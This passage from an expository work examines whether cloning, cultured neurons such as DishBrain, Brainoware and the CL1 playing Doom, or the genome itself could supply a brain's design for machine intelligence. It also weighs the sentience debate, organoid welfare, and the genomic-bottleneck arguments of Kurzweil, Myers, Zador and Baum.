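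All six were healthy at one month. Other clones have been less healthy, often because the egg did not fully reset the donor's DNA. According to *Study on Hematological and Biochemical Characters of Cloned Duroc Pigs*, cloned piglets have more malformations than other piglets and die more often around the time of birth. Those that survive can be hard to tell from ordinary pigs. The same study compared the two on more than 40 blood measurements and found no significant differences.

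### What the clone doesn't get

A skin cell contains no record of the donor's synapses. If memories consist of changes in those synapses, as most neuroscientists think, nuclear transfer can't pass them on. Using a brain cell instead wouldn't help, because the procedure would still transfer the cell's genome but none of its connections to other cells.

The clone's brain then forms its own connections from scratch, and animals with the same genome don't end up with identical wiring. Laboratory roundworms of one strain are nearly identical genetically because they fertilise themselves, yet their synapses differ widely. Synapses also differ widely between the two sides of a single fly's brain. The next section discusses how far genes determine the wiring.

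Identical twins are natural clones, and each has memories that the other lacks. Twins usually have more in common than a clone and its donor, because they develop in the same womb and tend to grow up in the same home. A clone normally develops in a different womb and grows up years later. It also gets a small amount of its DNA from the egg's mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy.

Studies of behaviour in cloned animals have produced mixed results. *Detour test performance of cloned minipigs from three different clone populations* reviews some pig studies that found no difference in behaviour between cloned and naturally bred animals, and some dog studies that found that clones resembled one another. The cloning procedure, the womb, the mother's care and rearing conditions can all influence a clone's behaviour. This makes a clone's temperament hard to predict from its donor's, though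 it has no bearing on memory.

Breeders can accept these limits because they are paying for a genome, which cloning copies. A prize boar produces a limited amount of semen, and a clone with the same genes can add to the supply.

### Cloning an exceptional person

Cloning a great scientist would produce a baby with none of the scientist's knowledge, who would need about two decades of care and education and might prefer to do something else. No laboratory has demonstrated the birth of a cloned human. At the boar study's success rate, each birth would take about 200 embryos. The pig team put 300 embryos into some of its sows, which nobody would do with a woman.

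Suppose the procedure became safe. The clone would probably still be less exceptional than the donor, because people who reach the very top usually had luck and a favourable upbringing as well as unusual genes. A simple calculation shows the size of the effect. Let r be the correlation between the test scores of a donor and a clone raised in another family. On a scale with an average of 100, the best prediction for the clone is

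clone's expected score = 100 + r × (donor's score − 100)

If r is 0.7, a value chosen here for illustration, and the donor scored 160, a clone's expected score is 142. Individual clones would vary around that figure by about 11 points in either direction, given the usual standard deviation of 15. A score of 142 is very high, so cloning could in principle produce more gifted people. But the calculation covers only test scores, so it can't be used to estimate how many clones would make discoveries.

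Such a programme would not produce machine intelligence in any case. A clone thinks at human speed, and nobody can pause, edit or duplicate one. The clone would also be a person with the same rights as anyone else, including the right to refuse the work they were created to do.

### DishBrain: neurons that play Pong

Unlike cloned animals, neurons in a dish have no plans of their own, and engineers can connect them directly to a computer, as researchers have done for more than 20 years. *Emerging brain organoids* describes experiments by Shahaf and Marom in which cultures of rat cortex learned to produce an expected response to a localised stimulus repeated at a low frequency. In 2004, Thomas DeMarse at the University of Florida reported that 25,000 rat neurons had learned to fly a simulated fighter jet.

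The best-known experiment came from Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team connected cultures of neurons to a version of the arcade game *Pong* in which a single paddle has to intercept a ball, a system they called DishBrain. Some cultures contained about 800,000 cells from the cortex of mouse embryos, and others about a million human cells, which the team made by turning skin cells into stem cells and then into cortical neurons. The mouse cultures were ready after about ten days and the human ones after about 80.

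The cells grew in a flat layer on a chip with 26,400 electrodes in eight square millimetres. The system could read 1,024 of these at once, but it sent signals in through only eight. The choice of electrode indicated where the ball was relative to the paddle, and the pulses sped up from four to 40 a second as the ball approached. Every ten milliseconds, software counted the spikes in two other sets of regions. More activity in one set moved the paddle up, and more in the other moved it down.

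The team could not explain the rules to the cultures, so it needed a form of reward and punishment. After a hit, all eight electrodes delivered the same regular burst for a tenth of a second. After a miss, they delivered stronger pulses at random places and times for four seconds. The stimulation then stopped for four seconds before the ball set off in a random direction.

Kagan and colleagues took this idea from the free energy principle, a theory by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who co-wrote the paper. It holds that neural systems act in ways that keep their input predictable. If so, a culture should come to avoid activity that triggers random pulses, which requires hitting the ball.

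#### How much did the cultures improve?

Across 399 sessions of 20 minutes each, Kagan and colleagues compared the average number of hits per rally in the first five minutes with the average in the last 15.

| What controlled the paddle | Sessions | Improved during the session? |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse neurons | 101 | Yes |
| Human neurons | 138 | Yes |
| Neurons that received no signals | 42 | No |
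| A chip with liquid but no cells | 80 | No |
| Random noise from a computer | 38 | No |

Human kidney cells, which don't fire spikes, did not improve either. The human neurons began worse than the empty chip, so part of their gain just made up for a worse start. But by the last 15 minutes, both kinds of neuron had longer rallies than every control in the table.

The improvement was real but modest. The paper gives a t statistic of 6.15 for the mouse cultures and 10.44 for the human ones. A t statistic divides an average change by the uncertainty in that average. If each session served as its own comparison, dividing t by the square root of the number of sessions gives the size of the average gain:

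mouse: 6.15 / √101 ≈ 0.6

human: 10.44 / √138 ≈ 0.9

These figures are multiples of the standard deviation of the gains, a measure of how much the gains varied between sessions. If the gains followed a bell curve, about 73% of sessions with mouse neurons and 81% of those with human neurons would have shown some improvement, compared with 50% for a player that learned nothing. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the number of sessions suggests, because the 239 sessions with neurons came from only 20 cultures, and sessions from one culture are not independent.

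The play stayed poor in absolute terms. Kagan and colleagues counted anything over three hits as a long rally. A later paper from the company gives an average of 69 rallies per 20-minute session, or one every 17 seconds. Eight seconds of feedback and silence followed each miss, so the ball was in play for only about nine seconds at a time. The mouse cultures also missed the opening serve about as often as the empty chip did.

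#### What did the learning?

The surrounding software did little of the learning. It had no trained weights between the neurons and the paddle, only a correction that scaled each region's activity towards 20 spikes a second. Without this correction, a culture with one busier side pushed the paddle permanently in one direction. In a pilot study, an algorithm tried different layouts of the regions and favoured those that led to more hits. Kagan and colleagues then used the layout chosen most often for all later cultures, so the algorithm can't explain why scores rose during a session.

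In the pilot, chips without cells seemed to prefer certain layouts too, which suggested that the software was counting its own pulses as spikes. The team changed the program to ignore all motor readings whenever it sent a pulse.

A second experiment, with 486 sessions, tested whether feedback mattered. Some cultures received the usual pulses. For others, the team replaced the random pulses with four seconds of silence and removed the burst after a hit. In a third condition, the ball bounced off the back wall after a miss and play continued. Only the cultures that received the usual pulses improved during the session, so information about the ball was not enough without feedback.

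It is less clear that the free energy principle explains the result. Kagan and colleagues used the entropy of the cells' firing as a rough measure of surprise. If p is the probability that a group of electrodes records a spike within a tenth of a second, the entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is highest, at one bit, when the probability of a spike, p, is 0.5, and falls to 0.47 bits when p is 0.1. Entropy was lower during play than at rest and rose after the random pulses, as the theory predicts. But it rose further after silence, although the cultures learned less with silence than with the pulses.

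Kagan and colleagues call these findings supportive but not conclusive. They also mention that regular bursts may simply strengthen the connections that had just been active, while random pulses disrupt them, which would not require the culture to have any drive to predict. The cultures also seemed not to retain what they had learned from one session to the next.

### The argument over "sentience"

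Many neuroscientists were more annoyed by the paper's title than by its data. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (2023), thirty of them, including Balci and Ben Hamed, objected to the claim that a single layer of neurons had shown "intelligent and sentient behavior". Tara Spires-Jones was more relaxed in comments published by the Science Media Centre, calling the work "super cool" and describing the cultures' behaviour as simple circuit responses of the kind one would expect from neurons.

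Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) reply in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* and deny that they were seeking publicity. They had defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, and they say they meant the word in a deflationary, technical sense, much as the free energy literature uses "surprise" and "belief". They accept that they left out some earlier work that the critics identified, and they propose that papers in the field include glossaries.

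The definition makes the claim defensible but much less interesting. A spam filter that learns also adapts its internal state to its input, and hardly anyone would call it sentient. To most readers, "sentient" suggests feeling. The neuroscientist Anil Seth avoids the term in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* because some writers use it for mere responsiveness and others for experiences that feel good or bad. Kagan has never claimed that DishBrain is sentient in the second sense. He told Scientific American in 2022 that the neurons showed no signs of consciousness.

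### Organoid intelligence and Brainoware

A flat layer of cells has little of a brain's structure. An organoid, which is a small three-dimensional tissue that is grown from stem cells and resembles part of an organ, has somewhat more. Brain organoids develop several of the cell types found in a human cortex and partly organise themselves, though they are not miniature brains.

In 2023 Thomas Hartung of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues set out a research programme called organoid intelligence, which aims to use such tissue for computing. *First Organoid Intelligence (OI) workshop to form an OI community* gives the main motive: a human brain runs on about 20 watts, and the organisers think no computer matches its efficiency or ability to keep learning. *Opportunities and Challenges of Brain-on-a-Chip Interfaces* lists faster decisions as another hoped-for benefit. Feng Guo of Indiana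 University Bloomington estimates that silicon AI with computing power comparable to a brain's would use at least a million times as much energy, or 20 megawatts or more.

The 20-watt figure is for a complete brain with an evolved layout and a body to feed it, both of which an organoid lacks. A fair comparison would have to include the power used by the incubator, the pumps and the computer that reads the cells, and compare the two systems on a task that both can do.

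Guo's own group produced the programme's best-known result in 2023. Their system, Brainoware, places a human brain organoid on an electrode array. Software converts recorded speech into a pattern of electrical pulses, and a second program classifies the sound from the organoid's response. Accuracy reached 78%, give or take 5 percentage points.

Brainoware relied on a trained program to recognise speech from the organoid's activity. In this technique, called reservoir computing, an input sets off complicated activity in an untrained network, and engineers train only a simple program that reads the activity. Brainoware's program used logistic regression, which scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of firing rates, much like the trained readouts in some of the virtual-fly projects. The organoid can be useful without understanding speech, provided that different sounds produce different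 activity in it.

Any contribution from the tissue itself would appear in the change over time. *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms* reports that accuracy rose from about 51% to 78% with training, and describes changes in the organoid's connections. This suggests that repeated stimulation altered the tissue in a helpful way, although the 78% measures the performance of the organoid and the regression together.

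Other groups have given cultures control tasks, in which the output steers something. *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing* compares several systems. All the steering tasks it lists used flat cultures, while the organoid did classification and prediction.

| Task | Tissue | How software read it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising speech | Organoid | Logistic regression on firing rates | 78% correct |
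| Predicting a chaotic equation | Organoid | Linear regression on firing rates | Regression score of 0.82 |
| Steering towards an object | Flat culture | Firing rates in chosen regions | Arrived in 279 seconds, with nearly all turns correct |
| Following a path | Flat culture | A trained readout | Completed the path |

The culture deserves more credit in the steering task than in the path task, although the last two rows look similar. In the steering task, the rule for turning activity into movement was simple, so the result depended mostly on the culture and on how the engineers delivered their signals. In the path task, an algorithm called FORCE learning kept adjusting the readout until the output was right, and the culture mostly supplied varied activity.

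### Do neurons learn faster than algorithms?

*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) tested the claim about learning speed by comparing DishBrain recordings with three standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms. Each algorithm got 70 rallies, about as many as a culture plays in a session. The cultures did better on various measures of play.

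Seventy rallies is very early to stop training such an algorithm, which begins with random weights and usually needs far more practice. Khajehnejad and colleagues acknowledge that, with more training, algorithms of this type have beaten human experts at numerous Atari games. The result suggests that cultures adjust quickly to a simple task, but it does not show that they would get better with longer practice. In the original experiment, they relearned the game every session.

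It is also not an independent replication, because it comes from Cortical Labs and reuses the company's system and data. A laboratory with no stake in the company would need to grow new cultures and repeat the *Pong* experiment, ideally after announcing how it would analyse the results. The older work on rat neurons makes it plausible that such a test would find some learning.

### CL1 and Doom

Cortical Labs now sells a machine called the CL1, which keeps neurons alive on a chip and lets customers send them signals by writing code. TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026) reports that the CL1 has 59 electrodes and that the first 115 units shipped in 2025. The company promises on its website neural systems that need "minimal energy and training data to master complex tasks".

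In February 2026 the company released a video of about 200,000 human neurons playing the shooting game *Doom*. According to Tom's Hardware's *‘200,000 living human neurons’ on a microchip demonstrated playing Doom*, independent researcher Sean Cole had written software that turned the game's picture into patterns of stimulation, and the neurons' patterns of spikes into moving or shooting. The character wandered the corridors, fired clumsily and died often. Kagan says in the video that the system is "absolutely not" an esports champion, but that the neurons are learning.

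This time the software may have done much of the playing. Cole combined the neurons with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the decoder that interprets their activity is also trainable. *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* (Buntz, 2026) quotes a warning from Cole's notes that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that it may learn to play the game itself without relying on the cells. To check for this, Cole made it possible for users to replace the neurons' signal with noise or silence and see whether performance drops. Most of the demonstrations with virtual flies had no such test.

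Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reports that the neurons and algorithm together outperformed the algorithm alone, but gives no figures. For *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, Buntz (2026) ran Cole's code without any living cells, and the character never killed anything. In the main set of 451 runs, 27% of those with the signal intact passed a modest survival score, compared with 7% for noise and 8% for silence.

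Buntz concludes that the decoder can't succeed while ignoring its input, but a plain wire carrying information about the game would pass the same test. Buntz also says the experiment can't show that neurons learn, because no neurons took part. Showing that would require running the same checks on a living culture, and also replacing the culture with an electronic circuit that passes signals on but cannot change. If the system improved more with the culture than with the circuit, the cells would be responsible for some of the improvement.

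### What limits living computers

A DishBrain culture has five to seven times as many cells as a fly has neurons, but Kagan himself says the system is less complex than an insect. Some of the reasons are practical problems that engineers may overcome, while others come from growing neurons outside an animal.

#### Blood supply and lifespan

A brain's blood vessels bring oxygen close to every cell. An organoid normally has none, so food and oxygen have to seep in from the surface, and cells near the centre of a large organoid die. *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence* describes systems of tiny channels that could do the job of blood vessels. A flat culture avoids this problem, but having only two dimensions greatly limits how its neurons can connect.

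The CL1 can keep its cells alive for up to six months. Organoids can last longer. *Model systems for emulating human tissue and physiology in psychiatric research* reports extensive electrical activity in organoids at 12 months, along with myelin, the insulation that speeds signals along axons. Engineers can copy an artificial network's weights to a thousand machines in minutes, but nobody can read out a trained culture's synapses and install them in a new one, so whatever a culture has learned is lost when it dies.

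#### Variation between cultures

Neurons settle on a chip at random and form their own connections, so every culture is different. In DishBrain, cultures with more evenly spread activity played better, and a strong imbalance between the two sets of motor regions seemed to prevent cultures from outperforming the controls. Unlike identical computers, which are expected to run the same program in the same way, two cultures may each need their own training, and one may never learn.

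#### Input, output and the missing body

DishBrain received all its sensory input through eight electrodes, while a human optic nerve has about a million fibres. Adding electrodes is of limited help with organoids, because a flat chip touches only the neurons at the surface. Stimulation is also crude, because each pulse affects whatever parts of cells lie nearby. The system can't distinguish a spike in a cell body from electrical activity in its branches. Sessions had to be short because cells did not survive more than an hour and a half of testing. The culture probably warmed up and lost water.

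The cultures also have no body. An animal feels where its limbs are, gets hungry, and has brain regions that evolved to turn those signals into learning. DishBrain could sense the paddle's position only through the ball signals. Kagan and colleagues suggest that it failed to remember *Pong* partly because cortical cells are not specialised for long-term memory, and they propose trying other cell types and more complex structures. Each addition would make the culture more like a real brain and the ethical question below harder to dismiss.

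Neuron cultures bear on the argument from evolution because they test how much of a brain's ability comes from its cells alone. Neurons grown in a random layer on a chip can adjust to simple feedback, but they have not shown memory from one day to the next or competent play at any game. Much of what makes a brain capable therefore seems to lie in its layout, its development and its connection to a body.

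### Could a culture suffer?

Some people object that software models of brains can't have experiences because only living tissue can. That objection doesn't apply to a culture of human neurons, which is living tissue. People who hold this view could still deny that the culture feels anything, since a biological theory can also require a living brain of the right kind. Functionalists would look at how the cells are organised instead, and a random layer of cells with eight inputs has very little of the organisation they associate with consciousness.

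Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023), in *Playing Brains*, use the developers' own theory to argue for caution. If neurons strive to avoid unpredictable input, as the free energy principle suggests, then DishBrain trains them by repeatedly imposing what they strive to avoid, which might amount to artificial suffering. The argument assumes that the theory is correct and that neurons that avoid a signal also mind it. Plants and thermostats respond in ways that keep conditions within limits, but few people think they mind when conditions change.

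Kagan rejects the comparison with animals. He told Scientific American that asking whether the neurons like playing *Doom* is like asking whether a computer likes the reward function in a reinforcement learning program. That is a reasonable description of how the system works, but it would not persuade anyone who thinks that being made of neurons matters. According to a commentary from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, DishBrain is indeed not self-aware, but later versions will need more care.

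*What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* addresses the question for three-dimensional tissue. Some of this tissue produces electrical activity resembling a human EEG, a recording of brain waves from the scalp. The resemblance is weak evidence, because an EEG measures the combined rhythm of very many cells, and quite different networks can produce the same rhythm. Organoids also can't report what they feel, and most have no behaviour that anyone could infer it from.

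Researchers have begun to prepare for the possibility that neurons grown in a dish could suffer, though they haven't settled whether they can. Participants at a 2025 meeting in Asilomar, California, agreed on three urgent needs, according to Stanford's *2025 Asilomar Conference on Oversight of Neural Organoids* (2026): continuous monitoring of the field, better communication with the public, and guidance broad enough to anticipate major ethical concerns. They left open who should do the monitoring and who should pay for it. The case that flat cultures suffer is currently weak. It would be stronger for larger organoids if engineers gave them lasting memory, richer senses and a working system for punishment. These changes would also make the organoids better computers.

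## How much of a brain is written in its genome

Every brain grows from a fertilised egg, following instructions in the egg's DNA. The human genome fits on a memory stick and anyone can download it, while mapping a human brain would take thousands of microscopes. But getting evolution's design from the DNA instead of the brain would at best yield a newborn's brain without any memories, since a clone inherits only the genome.

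### Kurzweil's million lines of code

In 2010 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil argued that the size of the genome limits how complicated the brain's design can be. Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, quotes a press report of the calculation:

1. The design of the brain is in the genome.
2. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs, the letters of DNA. There are four possible letters, so each takes two bits. That makes 6 billion bits, or about 800 million bytes (750 million, to be exact).
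3. Much of the genome is repetitive, and compression reduces it to about 50 million bytes.
4. About half of that concerns the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes.
5. This is equivalent to a million lines of code.

Kurzweil's estimates of the useful content of the whole genome vary. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he put it at 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word, and in Terasem Journals he gave 50 to 100 million. The third step is also doubtful, because repeated stretches of DNA have picked up different mutations, and a lossless file would have to record them all. But this hardly affects the argument, since even the uncompressed 750 million bytes is small for the design of a human brain.

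### Myers's objection and Kurzweil's answer

P. Z. Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, rejected the first step. He argued that the genome contains molecular tools and conditions for using them, and that the brain takes shape only as billions of cells respond to each other and their surroundings. "The genome is not the program; it's the data," he wrote, and he regarded the whole course of development as the program.

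One of Myers's examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids. He estimated that it would take up about 12 bytes of Kurzweil's compressed code, but nobody could work out from those bytes what RHEB does. Biologists learned by experiment that it activates one group of proteins, inhibits another and helps control how fast cells multiply. Simulating a brain from its DNA would require this kind of knowledge about every protein involved. Myers added that nobody could yet predict how a protein folds from its sequence. Programs such as AlphaFold now do this well for many proteins, but a protein's shape doesn't reveal everything it does in a living cell.

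Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed building a brain from DNA, and that he had used the genome to rebut the idea that a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. He said he expected scientists to understand the brain's basic principles within two decades, not one, as Myers had reported. As further evidence of a simple design, he pointed out that the cerebellum repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and the cortex repeats a more complex module about a billion times.

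In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers (2010) agreed that the cortex repeats similar elements, but said that each neuron has its own shape and connections, and that the genome doesn't specify these differences. He compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel chip and concludes that Microsoft Word must be simple. He argued that development keeps adding information to what was there at the start. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) took a position between Kurzweil's and Myers's, and noted that the more scientists learn about the brain, the more complexity they find.

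### A short recipe can be hard to run and hard to find

Kurzweil is right about one thing that Myers does not concede. Information theorists can measure an object's complexity by the length of its shortest complete description. A few lines of code can print a billion digits of pi, so by this measure those digits are simple, however random they look. Running a fixed process on a short description can't make the result more complex in this sense. Any extra information has to come from outside:

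description of a newborn's brain ≤ genome + egg and womb + laws of chemistry + chance events

Chance events could be by far the largest source of the information in a brain. An axon that could have joined either of two neighbours joins one of them, and this happens many times. But a simulator would need a list of these accidents only to copy a particular brain. It could use random numbers to grow a typical one. Myers's point about unique neurons therefore shows that nobody could recover Kurzweil's own brain from his DNA, but Kurzweil hadn't claimed that anyone could. The chip analogy works better for what people learn after birth, because education, like software, comes from outside.

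A short description can still take an enormous amount of computing to carry out. One example is the instruction to find the network that plays the board game Go as well as possible, given the rules. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, uses this example in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) to make a different point, which is how much a simple rule can specify.

The genome's recipe has the same problem, because a computer would have to simulate the chemistry that real molecules carry out in an embryo. By Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate, tracking proteins and gene activity across a human brain would take over 50 million supercomputers like El Capitan. A programmer could leave out any chemistry that doesn't affect the result, but would first have to know which chemistry that is, and Myers considers that knowledge missing.

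A recipe for a brain is hard to find only if it has to be new, because the human genome has already been sequenced. Guessing a new one would be hopeless, since the number of possible 25-million-byte files has about 60 million digits. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) considers whether AI researchers could design a network that has only as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes but does at least as much computation as a brain. She is sceptical, because typical networks perform between one and 100 operations per adjustable number at each step, and this one would perform millions. Its designers would need to know much more about how the system should work, and existing training methods might not find good settings for it.

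### The genomic bottleneck

A list of the brain's connections would be far longer than the genome. To identify one neuron among 86 billion takes log₂(86 billion) ≈ 36.3 bits, which rounds up to 37. If each neuron has 1,000 outgoing synapses, the sums are

genome: 3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits

connections: 86 × 10⁹ × 1,000 × 37 ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits

The list is about 530,000 times as long as the genome, even without synapse strengths. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. *Lost in translation* makes a deliberately low estimate by counting only one bit for each of about 100 trillion synapses, and the genome is still much too small to hold that much information.

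| Assumptions | Bits needed | Multiple of the genome |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 synapses per neuron, each to any neuron | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ | 530,000 |
| 10,000 synapses per neuron, each to any neuron | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 5.3 million |
| 1,000 synapses per neuron, each to one of the nearest million | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 290,000 |
| 100 trillion synapses at one bit each | 10¹⁴ | 17,000 |

Zador starts from 100 billion neurons and concludes that the genome is at least six orders of magnitude, or a million times, too small. His own figures give a little less, about 460,000 times, because he needs 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits and allows the genome one gigabyte, or 8 × 10⁹ bits.

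The roundworm's genome has more than enough room to specify its wiring. It can hold about 200 million bits, and a table showing which of the worm's 302 neurons connect to which needs only about 91,000. Yet worms of the same strain are wired differently, so the genome doesn't fix every connection. Genome size also doesn't indicate how complex a brain is. Mice and humans have genomes of about the same length, although humans have more than 1,000 times as many neurons, and the marbled lungfish has over 40 times as much DNA as either.

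A mammal's genome must therefore contain rules for growing connections. The rule "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to lay out a grid of any size. More useful rules depend on molecules on each cell's surface that help an axon recognise its target. Such rules can't make every connection the same in everyone, and *Lost in translation* concludes that much of the brain's functional organisation must differ between people.

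If modellers knew the rules for wiring a brain, they could generate a typical one without tracing every axon. Blue Brain's wiring rule was an early attempt at this, but the MICrONS data showed that real neurons connect more selectively than the rule predicts. Nobody can yet work out the genome's own rules from the DNA.

### Animals born ready

Zador argues that these inherited rules explain most of what animals can do. Spiders hunt from birth, colts walk within hours, and rats avoid the smell of fox urine without having learned to. Deer mice are a cleaner test, because closely related species dig burrows of different lengths and shapes. When mothers of one species raised pups of another, the pups grew up to dig like their biological parents.

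Natural selection favours animals that are competent early. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, and another starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If the adults are equally good, more of the first species will survive the month, and they can breed sooner. Learning is an advantage when it leads to better adult performance or when the surroundings change too quickly for genes to adapt. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local ones are.

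Inherited circuits also make learning easier. Rats have place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular spot. These cells form a map the first time a pup explores outside the nest, so rats are born with the ability to learn a map of each place.

Zador therefore thinks it is misleading to compare training an AI model with a child's learning. One image system needed over ten million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every few seconds, day and night, for a year to get that many. He suggests that training is more like evolution and a child's learning combined, and that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for it as "supervised learning".

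His essay also argues for copying at least some of the brain's design. He expects a machine that does what people do to need a structure like a brain's. In 2019 he wrote that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning. Language models have since made that judgement out of date without copying the brain's wiring. This weakens his claim about structure but not his evidence about animals.

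### Generating a network from a small genome

Zador and three colleagues tested whether a small genome can encode a network that works before it has learned anything (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*). They used a large artificial network to do a task and a much smaller one, the "g-network", to generate the large one's weights. For recognising handwritten digits, they gave each neuron in the large network a ten-bit label, loosely inspired by the molecules on real neurons. The program set each connection by feeding the labels of its two neurons into the g-network, which returned a weight.

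Training goes round in a loop:

1. The program trains the large network briefly on its task.
2. It adjusts the g-network to reproduce the large network's new weights as closely as possible.
3. It replaces the large network's weights with those the g-network generates.

For the image tasks, it went through these steps 500 times. The g-network is too small to store every weight, so it must capture patterns in them. Shuvaev and colleagues describe the goal as making this quantity as small as possible:

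J = E₀ + γH

E₀ is the large network's error when the network is first generated, H is the amount of information in the g-network, and γ sets the balance between them. In practice, they fixed the g-network's size and minimized the error.

The digit network has 636,010 adjustable numbers, and the g-networks that generated it had 1,973 in total, a 322-fold compression. An untrained network with random weights would score about 10% on either task in the table.

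| Task | Compression | Score before any training | Score of a normally trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Shuffling the generated weights reduced the digit score to chance, so the arrangement of the weights mattered. On the video game *BeamRider*, newly generated networks played almost as well as trained ones, even at about 3,500-fold compression. Networks controlling HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal, also started close to their final performance, though at only 4.9-fold compression.

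Shuvaev and colleagues also expected compression to help with new tasks, but the results were mixed. Generated networks started with higher scores but improved no faster than ordinary ones. A network generated for digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than one with random weights. But a network generated for photographs was as good a starting point for learning to read house numbers as a full copy of the trained weights. The results were better still for HalfCheetah, which ordinary training often taught to tumble or slide on its back. The generated versions ran normally and adapted faster when gravity rose by 50%.

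The experiment shows that a small genome can store a good deal of competence, but finding that genome took more computation than training the digit network directly. Ordinary training took about 20 passes through the images, while the g-network method took 500 rounds on a sixth of the images each, or about 83 passes, plus the work of training the g-network itself. The method also writes what the large network learns back into the genome, which animals can't do, as Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge. Even 3,500-fold compression is far below the ratio for a human brain.

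The g-network's developers argue that their method could extend to very large networks, because the labels that identify neurons lengthen slowly as a network grows. Ten binary digits can distinguish 1,024 neurons, and 37 are enough for 86 billion. But being able to label every neuron doesn't guarantee that a small g-network could give them all useful connections.

Later work has begun to test other kinds of network. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) uses a small network to generate the weights of a network that is divided into modules and recurrent, meaning that signals can loop back. On two tasks, including deciding whether a count is odd or even, the generated networks performed as well as directly trained ones, and their weights were much easier to compress. This experiment also used gradient descent, the usual way of training AI, and the paper leaves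 evolutionary search for future work. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes another version in which the genome sets a range of likely strengths for each synapse. This is more like biology, where the same genes produce somewhat different brains.

### Baum's compressed program

The computer scientist Eric Baum had already built a theory of mind around compression in his 2004 book *What Is Thought?*. In a talk abstract, also titled *What is Thought?*, Baum (2004) calls the genome "compact source code" and says that the brain embodies the running program. He bases this on a machine learning result that a short program that fits many examples will probably work on new ones, while a long program may only have memorised the examples. Zador illustrates the danger with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. "Add two" predicts 10, but a formula with five adjustable numbers can fit the same sequence and predict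 42.

Baum argues that evolution tested genomes in a vast number of creatures and packed what worked into very little DNA, so the resulting program should cope with situations that no ancestor faced. Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes Baum's estimates of about 80 million bits (10 million bytes) for the program in human DNA and very roughly 10³⁵ for the number of creatures that lived on the way to humans. Even 10³⁵ random guesses could find a program of only about 116 bits, because 2¹¹⁶ is close to 10³⁵.

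Baum then imagines a search that needs only n⁴ attempts to find the best program of n bits. For n = 80 million, that is about 4 × 10³¹ attempts, which evolution could have managed. The calculation shows that evolution must have been much more efficient than blind guessing, but it doesn't prove that evolution worked this way, because Baum chose n⁴ as an illustration.

Part of the explanation is that evolution reuses parts and changes working designs a little at a time. Baum (2009), in *Project to Build Programs that Understand*, points out that a single mutation can give a fly a complete, recognisable extra pair of wings. In a growing limb, muscles attach to the bones, nerves grow towards the muscles, and blood vessels grow towards cells that lack oxygen. A mutation that lengthens a bone can therefore succeed without matching mutations for the surrounding tissues.

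The genome's compactness also makes it hard to read. It doesn't describe the finished limb directly, because much of the arrangement emerges as the cells grow, and one gene may serve several purposes. Baum thinks such compact code may be inherently hard to understand. He also thinks writing an equivalent by hand is hopeless, partly because finding the shortest program for a task is generally NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast method for it. If he is right, copying a finished brain is in one respect easier than writing an equivalent of its genome, because development has already filled in the details.

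Palermo finds the argument intriguing but doubts that evolution resembles a search for the shortest program that reproduces fixed data. Evolution has no fixed target, and it is unclear whether humans are fitter than ants, which number about 10¹⁶. DNA that helped our ancestors reproduce need not have encoded general intelligence. Baum himself attributes most of the difference between human and ape thinking to culture, which people accumulated through language and which is not stored in the genome.

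### Inborn circuits or a general learning rule?

Baum and Zador both think evolution did most of the learning. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* presents the opposing view that the genome mainly supplies a general learning mechanism and experience builds the mind's specialised skills. The two sides disagree about how much of the genome's information is task-specific.

The genome's limited capacity doesn't settle how much of the brain is learned and how much is innate. Most of the detail in an adult's wiring can't come from the genome, but some of it may be due to chance rather than learning. The genome's 750 million bytes are also ample for a learning rule, with plenty of room left for specialized circuits.

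Some evidence favours a general learning rule. Visual and auditory cortex have similar wiring, as Zador acknowledges, so the same basic circuit may learn to process very different signals. People also learn to read and do algebra, skills too recent for evolution to have provided dedicated circuits. *The neuroscience of transformers* describes modern AI as a successful version of the same idea, in which many simple units learn by adjusting their connections.

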